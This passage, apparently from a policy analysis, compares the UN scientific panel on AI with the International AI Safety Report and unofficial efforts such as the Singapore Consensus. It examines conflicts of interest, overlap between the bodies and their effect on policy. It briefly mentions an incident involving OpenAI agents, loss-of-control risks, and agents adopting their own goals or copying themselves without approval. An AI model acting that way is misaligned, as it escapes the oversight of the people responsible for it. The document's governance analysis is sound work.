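Other members have ties to governments or to companies outside the United States. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief science officer, and at least two more members run or co-own firms that work with AI. Andrei Neznamov of Russia is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own language models. Ukraine objected to him and described him as "managing a leading State-owned bank", according to the United Nations summary of the vote, but his post covers only "human-centric AI". He also chairs Russia's national commission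 on AI ethics. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs a government committee on AI strategy, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors.

Four of the 40 members cannot outvote the rest, but members do much of the work in seven groups. If each member joined one group, the average group would have about six people, so one company scientist would make up about a sixth of it.

No Panel member works for OpenAI, but members employed by Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could also have had reasons to be too hard or too easy on it in the Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is a major investor in it. The Panel does not appear to have said whether any of these members stayed out of the discussion.

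Company employees have a smaller role in the Safety Report. The affiliations printed in the 2026 edition show no writer or senior adviser working for a frontier developer, and companies only comment on a draft.

Bengio's own roles are more of a problem for the Safety Report, because he has the final say. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. He already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when Britain commissioned him, and he now also co-chairs the UN Panel. In July he recommended more investment in AI research outside the big companies. He may well be right, but LawZero does this kind of research, as does Mila, which he also founded, and both could benefit from the money.

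### What counts as a conflict of interest

The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy when critics found errors in its 2007 reports and questioned its chairman's business connections. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and urged it to adopt a rigorous policy. Governments approved one in 2011.

In its current policy, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, while a bias is a strongly held view. The IPCC removes or manages conflicts, but it deals with bias by choosing authors who disagree. By this standard, Bengio's belief that AI could be catastrophic is a bias, and the sceptics among his senior advisers help to balance it. He would have to declare his post at LawZero as an interest. An employee of Google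 DeepMind would have to declare a financial interest, whatever they think about AI.

Before IPCC authors start work, they fill in a form about their jobs, consulting, research grants, investments, patents and unpaid positions. They also disclose who pays for their travel, which would be useful for the UN Panel to know about its own members because the resolution invites donors to offer travel support. The leaders of the working group check the form, and authors report any changes each year. An author with a conflict can, for example, sell the shares that cause it or stay out of the relevant discussions. If such steps would not resolve the conflict, the author normally has to leave.

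The IPCC can make an exception to its conflict-of-interest rules for an author whose contribution is unique, if it can keep the conflict from harming the report. A committee that includes two legal experts decides, and it must publish the conflict and its reasons. All other disclosure forms stay confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle.

Other bodies publish more about their experts' interests. The European Commission (2025) set rules for the scientific panel that helps it enforce the EU's AI Act. The panel's experts should be independent of every company that provides AI systems, and their declarations of interest should be public. The four company scientists on the UN Panel could not serve on it. The stricter rule makes sense for the EU panel because its experts may advise on enforcement against a particular company, while the UN Panel has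 no power over companies.

| Body | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Each expert's declaration |
| World Health Organization | Experts' interests, disclosed ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Only conflicts that it has decided to tolerate, with reasons |
| UN Panel | Members' main posts, but apparently no declarations |
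| Safety Report | Contributors' main affiliations |

An early draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates for the UN Panel to declare their interests. The final text makes declarations compulsory, but it does not say who should read them or what should happen if one reveals a conflict.

The Panel could draw on existing text when writing a policy. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, has published a proposed policy for another science panel that closely follows the IPCC's wording and adds peer review as a way to manage bias.

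### How much the UN Panel has made public

Governments asked about the Panel's methods before it had written anything. At the February vote on its members, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. In June the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

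Maria Ressa replied that members kept their disclosures up to date and had confidentiality arrangements, and that the Panel strictly limited who could attend its meetings or see its documents. If anyone worried about undue influence, she said, members discussed it openly among themselves. Her answer shows that the Panel has safeguards, but outsiders cannot check how well they work, and some, such as confidentiality, make the Panel harder to observe.

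Bengio said that members chose their own working groups, and that everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. At the end, every member could read the whole report and either sign off on it or have a disagreement stated at the back. Bengio said this meant that no member could veto the majority's view. Nobody had a disagreement stated.

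This is a reasonable procedure, and it answers part of the complaint that the Panel hides disagreement. But governments heard about it in a speech, and the July report does not describe it, so readers who see no dissents at the back of the report cannot tell that members could have added them.

In a July article, Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish its methods, meeting summaries, responses to outside comments and every member's declaration. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest that could exclude members from particular discussions. In October, they again listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their objections. The UN's *FAQ* and the last pages of the July report explain the Panel's legal status, staff and donors, but both were available before the July article. As of early December, the Panel does not appear to have replied to the critics or published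 rules of procedure or individual declarations.

The Safety Report has public rules but discloses less about its funding than the Panel does. It does not appear to publish its contributors' interests either.

### When to keep company scientists out

The ozone panels benefited from recruiting industry engineers. Electronics manufacturers, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, and their engineers helped show that factories could use other cleaners or skip the cleaning. Members of the technology panel declare their interests, and the treaty's secretariat posts the declarations online. The United Nations University (2025) similarly recommends that scientific panels use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest.

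The Panel loses little by excluding company scientists when outsiders know the same things. An economist does not need to work for Google to study wages, and the UN had thousands of applicants to choose from. The Panel loses more on subjects where few outsiders have practical experience, such as monitoring thousands of AI agents inside a company. Even then, appointing company scientists may add less knowledge than hoped, because employees usually owe their company confidentiality. A Meta researcher could explain how such monitoring works but would need permission to describe what Meta's own system had missed.

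Companies can also contribute as reviewers without having a seat, as eighteen did for the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel doesn't seem to have had a comparable outside review for its July report, so without its company members it would have had much less contact with people who build AI systems. If it adds such a review before its next report in May 2027, it will have less need for company scientists as members.

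A complete ban on company employees would also exclude some people whose main value to the Panel has little to do with their employer. Tadesse works for Microsoft, but he is also one of only eight African members and develops AI projects from Kenya. A professor whose laboratory depends on company grants could stay. Oweke points out that industry pays for much of AI research, so a ban would leave a lot of company influence in place. The IPCC's form would reveal both kinds of connection because it covers research funding as well as jobs.

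How much trust the Panel gains by limiting the role of company scientists depends on the subject. Few readers would mind if a Google scientist helped to write about screening for eye disease, but they would have good reason to object if employees of AI companies helped to decide what the Panel says about developers' liability or voluntary safety promises. On those subjects, company members could answer questions and leave the drafting and the final decision to others. The Panel would lose little expertise, since judging a liability rule takes lawyers and economists more than AI engineers. However, the Panel would do better to let company scientists help draft the section on the cost of monitoring AI agents, and to print their employers' names beside it.

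## How the two bodies relate to each other and to unofficial syntheses

The UN Panel and the Safety Report share a leader, much of their evidence and many of their readers, but they have no public agreement on how to divide the work. This was not a problem in 2023, when the UN had only a temporary advisory body on AI. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced that the new report would inform that body's work. Scientists under Bengio would review the research, and the UN's advisers would use the review in their proposals. This arrangement stopped making sense once the UN had its own scientific panel.

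### The division of labour

In 2024, before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum in which the UN would formally request a yearly report on advanced AI from independent scientists and explain how it would use the report. The two groups could observe each other's meetings, hold joint events and share some advisers or staff, but they should not become too dependent on each other. The scientists would publish more slowly if they had to wait for a UN process. If the UN took its whole account of advanced AI from them, countries outside the smaller group might reject the result. Pouget and colleagues also thought a good report could influence the UN without any formal link, as the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did after 2006.

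No such memorandum appears to exist. The main coordination so far has come from Bengio, who narrowed the second edition of the Safety Report partly to complement the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel has not avoided the Safety Report's subjects in return. Its first brief was on loss of control, which is at the centre of the Safety Report. It had a good reason, since somebody needed to assess the OpenAI incident and the Safety Report team had published nothing since February. In practice, the Panel covers almost every civilian subject, while the Safety Report goes deeper into a few severe risks.

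### Shared people and shared evidence

Besides Bengio, at least four members of the present UN Panel are listed as contributors to the 2025 Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was one of the writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also uses the Safety Report as a source, citing the 2026 edition in at least half a dozen places in its July report. Some of these citations support important judgements, such as that confidence in a model's safety depends largely on its developer's goodwill, or that existing governance measures are fragmented and insufficient. The Panel also took the idea of the evidence dilemma from the Safety Report.

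Citing an earlier review saved the Panel time, which it badly needed. But it also means that agreement between the two reports is not always independent confirmation. An official who finds the same statement about developers' goodwill in both may think that two groups of experts reached it independently from the evidence, when the Panel may have accepted the Safety Report's conclusion. The Panel could prevent this misunderstanding by also citing the original studies and saying which of them its members had checked.

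### Competition for time, money and authority

Good experts have limited time for unpaid or part-time work on assessments. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most Panel members had two or three meetings a week while preparing the July report, according to the United Nations transcript. A researcher with that schedule will struggle to review drafts for the Safety Report too. Bengio's own time may be the tightest constraint. If a third edition followed the second's schedule and was due in time for the Geneva summit, planning would have begun just as he was finishing the Panel's report. That overlap may be unrelated to the silence about a third edition, but such conflicts will recur while one person holds both jobs.

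Some governments also support both bodies. Germany, Japan and Spain help pay for the Panel, and all three have nominated advisers to the Safety Report. If Britain ever asks other countries to share the Safety Report's costs, these three would be obvious ones to approach.

Their sponsors compete more openly over status. In January 2025 the UK government announced that the first full Safety Report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". Eighteen months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its report "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". At the launch, António Guterres said the Panel provides "an authoritative reference point", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations FAQ contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" and does not mention the Safety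 Report, which had already appeared in an interim version and two full editions.

The UN's claim to be first is defensible if it emphasizes "opportunities", because the Safety Report is mainly about risks, or "global", because about 30 countries take part in the Safety Report and all 193 UN members could vote on the Panel. But the claim still misleads readers unfamiliar with the earlier work. The rivalry causes a practical problem when the two bodies disagree. For example, the Panel sounds surer than the Safety Report that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. Governments can quote whichever suits them, and neither body has explained the difference.

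### Merge, specialise or duplicate?

Few people have publicly argued for merging the two. Pouget and colleagues come closest, but only as a fallback. They thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if the world could have just one assessment. A merger would give officials in a small ministry a single report to read, spare the same experts from serving twice, and give the Safety Report the permanent home it lacks.

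A merger would also have serious drawbacks. A merged report would presumably exclude military AI, as the Panel does, and face the same American opposition. If governments then decided not to continue the Panel, they would end both assessments. Pouget and colleagues also doubted that the UN could match the technical knowledge of the British institute that supports the Safety Report.

Specialisation has more supporters. It was the main recommendation of Pouget and colleagues, and Bengio adopted a version of it when he narrowed the Safety Report. The UN describes the Panel as "complementary" to other efforts, which implies a division of work but doesn't specify one. A report on risks cannot satisfy everyone. In the 2024 interim edition, Ireland's nominee recorded a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". A report limited to risks can do little about this, whereas the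 Panel can cover benefits alongside risks. The weakness of specialisation is that both bodies can leave out a subject, as they have with copyright.

Deliberate duplication means asking both bodies the same question because one of them might get it wrong. Hardly anyone defends this as a general policy. Pouget and colleagues support a limited form, since they wanted the UN to make its own analysis of advanced AI even with a specialist report available. Their concern was legitimacy, but there is also a scientific argument for duplication. The disagreement between IARC and the European food safety agency about glyphosate drew attention to unpublished industry studies that only one of them had used. Readers would have had less reason to ask about those studies if only one agency had given a verdict.

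Having both bodies assess the same subject is useful only if they work independently, but at present the Panel cites the Safety Report and Bengio leads both. They should probably specialise on most subjects and overlap on a few where a mistake would be very harmful, such as loss of control. On those, someone other than Bengio should lead one of the two teams, and the teams should compare their conclusions only after each has written its own.

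### Reviews of evidence and signed statements

Several groups have assessed AI without a mandate from an international body. Some review evidence, while others publish statements for people to sign. One example of a statement is a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did two prominent Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who later worked on the Safety Report.

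The signatures showed governments that this fear was not confined to outsiders. But the sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or study. A person who feared that AI would escape human control could sign it, and so could a person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, though the two might want completely different laws. Readers can see who agreed but not why. With a review, they can trace a claim back to the research and check whether the research supports it.

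Other unofficial work falls between a pure statement and a full review.

| Work | Who convenes it | How the participants reach agreement | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government, with researchers | Rounds of comments on a draft and a two-day meeting | Research priorities, with references |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West | A small invited group works out a text and signs it | Short calls for specific action |
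| AI Index | Stanford University | A steering committee oversees a team that compiles data | Yearly statistics |
| AI100 | Stanford University | A panel of experts writes a joint report | A long view every five years |

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is only partly unofficial. No group of governments commissioned it, but Singapore organised the meetings behind it, and officials from the country's digital regulator were on the steering committee and in the secretariat. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, explained Singapore's interest by comparing AI to aviation. She said that Singapore makes no aircraft but has to care about how others build and maintain them, because so many people fly through its airport.

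The first meeting took place in April 2025 and the second in May 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the team drafted the text from the Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, sent it to the steering committee and everyone at the conference, and revised it several times in response to comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The text came out in July 2026. It is meant to contain points of "broad consensus", but as with the UN Panel, nobody has said how broad the consensus has to be.

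Casper and Mindermann call the Singapore group's work an "agenda-focused complement" to the Safety Report. The Safety Report summarizes what researchers know about a risk, while the Singapore group recommends what they should study next. On biological weapons, for example, the group wants more trials of how much AI helps an attacker, better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On AI-generated images of child abuse, it concludes that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

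The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the group added "societal resilience", which means preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also published a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent access only to what it needs for its task. Another is that people must be able to interrupt an agent while it is working. Developers supplied information about their own practices for the companion report. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some of the principles, especially those for groups of agents working together, are based on early-stage research.

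The group is sometimes bolder than the official bodies. It warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", without citing a study beside the sentence. The warning may be right, but a reader cannot check how the participants arrived at it, so here the Consensus is closer to a signed statement than to a review.

### The International Dialogues and the Stanford reports

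Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The participants are mostly well-known scientists and governance experts, and each meeting has ended with a statement.

These statements are much more specific than the 2023 sentence on extinction. The first called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Governments could turn these red lines into rules, and neither official body could have proposed them. But the statements give little of the reasoning behind their proposals, such as why safety needs a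 third of the budget rather than a tenth.

The AI Index has the opposite strengths. Its staff at Stanford collect and publish annual figures on subjects such as research, investment, model releases and legislation. Compiling these figures takes less agreement than judging whether AI might escape control, though the staff still have to decide what counts as a "notable" model. The UN Panel used the 2026 edition for the number of notable models from the United States, China and the rest of the world, and for the share produced by private companies. A source like this is valuable to an official body because it removes the need to build its own database.

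AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is far slower. It commissions a report every five years, and published the first two in 2016 and 2021. That interval is almost as long as an IPCC cycle, so AI100 is not a reliable source on current capabilities. It is useful as a record of how expert views change over decades. In 2016 its panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and considered machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely in the near future. Ten years later the UN Panel warned that current training methods could lead agents to adopt such goals.

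### What unofficial groups can do that official bodies cannot

The clearest advantage of unofficial groups is that they are free to recommend action. When reporters pressed the Panel's co-chairs for proposals in July, Bengio replied that "there are others who do" make them. According to the summary by Digital Watch, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advises the Safety Report, suggested in February that scientists could set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, instead of recommending one. The rules of both official bodies would probably allow this, but an unofficial group could try it first and take the blame if governments disliked the options.

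Unofficial groups can also bring Chinese and Western experts together quickly. Five of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee work at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese company reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Cooperation is easier when people take part as individuals, because they do not commit their governments or employers to anything. It is also easier on safety research, which a company can often share without helping a competitor much. Casper and Mindermann compare this research to the accident information that Boeing and Airbus share.

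However, the convenors choose whom to invite, and they often choose the same people. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang started the International Dialogues, sit on Singapore's steering committee and have all worked on the Safety Report. Agreement among these efforts is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than one would expect from the number of documents. The range of countries is also narrower, with 13 represented in Singapore compared with 37 on the UN Panel. A government that dislikes an unofficial text can ignore it without having to explain why.

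The official bodies can partly make up for this by examining unofficial work. The UN Panel could take one of Singapore's ten principles for AI agents, ask researchers in countries that were not at the meeting whether it would work there, and publish the findings. The Panel would not have to endorse the principle, and governments would learn more from the findings than from the list of people who agreed with it.

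## What effect the assessments have had on policy

A government can cite a scientific assessment, borrow its concepts, change a decision because of it, or rely on it for knowledge its own officials lack. The evidence differs for each use, and most of it could exist even if the assessment had no influence.

| Kind of influence | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
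| Citation | The assessment's name appears in a law, speech or declaration | Officials wanted support for a decision they had already made |
| Concepts | A text uses the assessment's categories, and drafts from before it came out did not | Both took the categories from an older source |
| Changed decision | Plans differ before and after publication, and records give the findings as a reason | An incident, an election or lobbying in the same weeks |
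| Capacity | A ministry without AI specialists starts asking companies better questions or writing its own rules | Somebody else paid for training or new staff |

British climate policy provides an example of an assessment influencing a decision. The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. A week later, ministers cited it when they asked the government's climate advisers whether to tighten the national target for 2050. The advisers recommended net zero emissions, and in June 2019 Parliament raised the legal target from an 80% cut to 100%. The ministers' request links the report to the law, but campaigners were also pressing for the change, so the report was not solely responsible.

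A citation alone is much weaker evidence that an assessment influenced an official text than a change between drafts that matches the assessment. Suppose one text in five has been influenced, and that 90% of the influenced texts and 60% of the others cite the assessment, the others perhaps out of courtesy. A citation then raises the chance of influence only from 20% to 27%. If half of the influenced texts but only 5% of the others changed between drafts to match the assessment, finding such a change would raise the chance from 20% to 71%. These percentages are invented, but they show why earlier drafts are worth looking for. An assessment can also influence a text that does not cite it, for example when a legislator's assistant reads a summary and never mentions it.

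### The summit texts

Governments made their clearest promise to use the Safety Report at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU said they would use assessments such as the Safety Report to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". The interim edition had been published only four days earlier, so the promise is unlikely to have been a response to its findings. Critics can hold the signatories to the promise, but no signatory seems to have published an account of how it has kept it.

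The most practical result of the Seoul summit was a promise by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks. That idea was older than the Safety Report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a framework in 2023.

The first full edition of the Safety Report came out twelve days before the Paris summit of February 2025. France had already named the event the AI Action Summit and planned much of it around jobs, innovation and AI in the public interest. The final statement praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but added no new safety requirements. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. Britain, which had commissioned the Safety Report, said the statement did not do enough on global governance and national security.

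A year later in New Delhi, the host country moved even further from the original subject. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from hazards towards spreading AI's benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The text released by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The second full edition of the Safety Report had come out less than three weeks earlier.

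A summit's host chooses the theme many months ahead, and diplomats negotiate most of the declaration before leaders arrive. A report published two or three weeks before the opening may get plenty of attention at the summit, but it comes too late to change the agenda. If the agenda does not reflect the report's warnings, that does not mean governments read and rejected them. A short update while the Swiss are still planning the Geneva summit of June 2027 would probably influence it more than a full edition in June.

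### Laws that resemble the Safety Report

The Safety Report may have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report covers all four. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's first edition, was one of his vice-chairs.

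The EU was concerned with the four risks in its code of practice before the Safety Report appeared. In March 2024, two months before the report's interim edition, the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, whose preamble mentioned weapons, offensive hacking, disinformation and problems of control. The first draft of the code named all four risks in November 2024, before the report's first full edition. The Safety Report may have helped the drafters decide what a good risk assessment involves, but it did not give the EU the idea of requiring one. Some of the same people, including Bengio and Privitera, worked on both the report and the code, so it is hard to separate the report's influence from what they would have advised anyway.

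The evidence of influence is somewhat stronger for a California law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to report four kinds of serious incident to the state, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. In the private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that these provisions draw on the Safety Report and on a study of frontier AI that California commissioned. If so, the Safety Report has influenced a binding law, but the remark is anonymous and it is unclear which provision came from which source.

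The idea of reporting incidents also predates the first edition of the Safety Report. In February 2024, a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to report stolen models and models that behaved unsafely on their own. The governor vetoed the bill that September and asked experts for advice, which led to the state's study. The Safety Report's most likely contribution was to give the experts and legislators evidence for incident reporting after the veto, when they needed a version that the governor would sign.

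Tanner and colleagues' participants also saw the Safety Report's three categories of risk in Chinese AI law, but checking this would mean finding the provisions and comparing them with earlier versions. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, does not fit the claim well, because it divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, whereas the Safety Report's categories are misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The participants may have had another text in mind. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the authorities reviewed the framework's classification for a third version, released on 14 September 2026.

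Politicians can also mention an assessment alongside a policy it did not cause. At the New Delhi session on the Safety Report, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo took up Bengio's point about AI-generated images that target women and children. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she then described a law that requires online services to remove such images once someone notifies them. Singapore had introduced the law the year before, so the 2026 edition could not have prompted it. Teo was using the law to show that a government can turn a known risk into a specific duty. That is a fair way to use the report, but it does not show that the report influenced policy.

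The Safety Report has most clearly influenced other experts. The UN Panel cites it repeatedly, and Singapore's research priorities drew on it. Officials who have never read the report can encounter its terms and evidence in such documents.

### What the Global Dialogue did with the Panel's report

At the launch of the UN Panel's July report, Maria Ressa explained why it made no recommendations, saying that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", according to the United Nations transcript. António Guterres promised in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the Global Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action". By that standard, the first Dialogue was a disappointment. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue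 on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, published in September.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN technology office, lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access
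- gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life
- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together

The UN Panel had also argued that access to AI is not enough without the capacity to shape it. Ministers may have adopted this idea from the Panel, but developing countries had been asking for capacity-building for years, and governments had ranked it first in the submissions they sent before the Panel wrote its report.

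None of the four areas mentions control, or even testing models before release, although the Panel's strongest warning was that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI, and the Dialogue held a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, had described the realities in the report as "impossible to set aside", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He was talking mainly about inequality, which the co-chairs did take up.

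Even the four areas may overstate the agreement. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars examined the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while the G77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The scholars thought that only universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, could lead to real commitments. The co-chairs acknowledged that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

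Participants in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues were more positive. They said that the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security. They also thought that the two assessments were part of the reason international forums were converging on the same list of risks. This is plausible, since both bodies give officials a common vocabulary, but the forums were also all reacting to the same incidents and new models.

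The report had little chance of a larger effect because it was published only five days before the opening session. That was too little time for many ministries to read it, consult each other and change a national position. Planners had suggested that Panel members could open the Dialogue's thematic discussions, according to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. Some delegates may have learned the findings only from a short talk there.

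The Panel could be most useful to governments with no AI experts of their own, but there is hardly any evidence yet, and nobody appears to have surveyed their ministries. The UN could ask twenty of these ministries now how they judge an AI supplier's safety claims, and ask again after the 2027 report. If the ministries were then asking suppliers better questions and could point to the passages in the report they had used, that would be better evidence of the Panel's usefulness than speeches praising it.

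### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel released its brief on the OpenAI agents, the Security Council discussed AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, convened the meeting and invited Bengio along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

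Other evidence suggests that the brief did not lead to the meeting, although it came first. The break-in had been public for weeks. The Council had also already held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Bengio's invitation is weak evidence of the Panel's standing, because he had been due to brief the Council a year earlier, before the Panel had any members. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described him at the time as a professor and co-president of LawZero. The brief probably gave the Council a detailed account of the incident that did not come from the company responsible.

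Bengio also went well beyond the Panel's findings. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. In July he had told reporters that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. He is free to advocate policies as an individual, but delegates may not distinguish his views from those of the Panel he co-chairs. If governments do set up an incident system, nobody will be able to credit the Panel alone, because OpenAI's Sam Altman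 asked the Council for something similar.

The governments responded with familiar positions. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN and that Britain's foreign secretary stressed company transparency. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Security Council does not appear to have adopted a decision.

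In the General Assembly's annual debate that week, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The increase began before the Panel existed and is due much more to ChatGPT than to any assessment.

As of early December, no national law or binding government decision seems to cite a Panel finding as its reason. Guterres mentioned the Panel in the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said it gives all countries the same evidence and that governments should use it to agree on common methods for evaluating AI risks. But he chose the Panel's members, so his praise is weak evidence of its influence on anyone else.

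### Measures that governments took for other reasons

Several of the most important AI measures of 2026 have no visible connection to either assessment. In June, President Trump signed an order on frontier models. According to Tanner and colleagues, it creates a classified process for deciding which models it covers and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. American officials were concerned about hacking, which the Safety Report also identifies as a risk, but they had companies' disclosures and their own agencies' knowledge to rely on. The same concern led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models that summer.

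At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed regulation and AI infrastructure over lunch with the heads of AI companies, who could answer questions directly. The EU retreated from regulation by postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, although those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, which the 2026 Safety Report does not focus on. By late September, the United States and China had made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal may matter more than anything said in Geneva, but there is no public sign that it came from the Panel's work.

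Governments in these cases were reacting to particular models, incidents and economic pressures. An assessment may still have shaped how some officials understood the problem. But the evidence does not support crediting the assessments when policy becomes stricter or blaming them when it becomes looser.

### Why the ozone panels achieved more than the IPCC

The ozone panels have the strongest record of influence, because governments had agreed in advance to reconsider their controls after each assessment. In 1989 the first panels reported that the Montreal Protocol's planned cuts would not be enough to repair the ozone layer. Governments agreed to a full phase-out of CFCs in 1990. After the next assessment, they moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The treaty made such changes unusually easy. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits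 on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification.

The panels did not achieve this alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals, more than a year before the treaty's panels first reported. The announcement came days after a review led by NASA found that ozone was declining, so scientific assessment also influenced a company directly, outside the treaty. It also helped that substitutes were becoming available, few companies made CFCs, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Governments have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls.

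The IPCC also influenced diplomacy. It published its first report in 1990, the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty that December, and governments signed the convention in 1992. However, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, but the increase shows that governments can accept an assessment, create a treaty in response and still fail to solve the problem.

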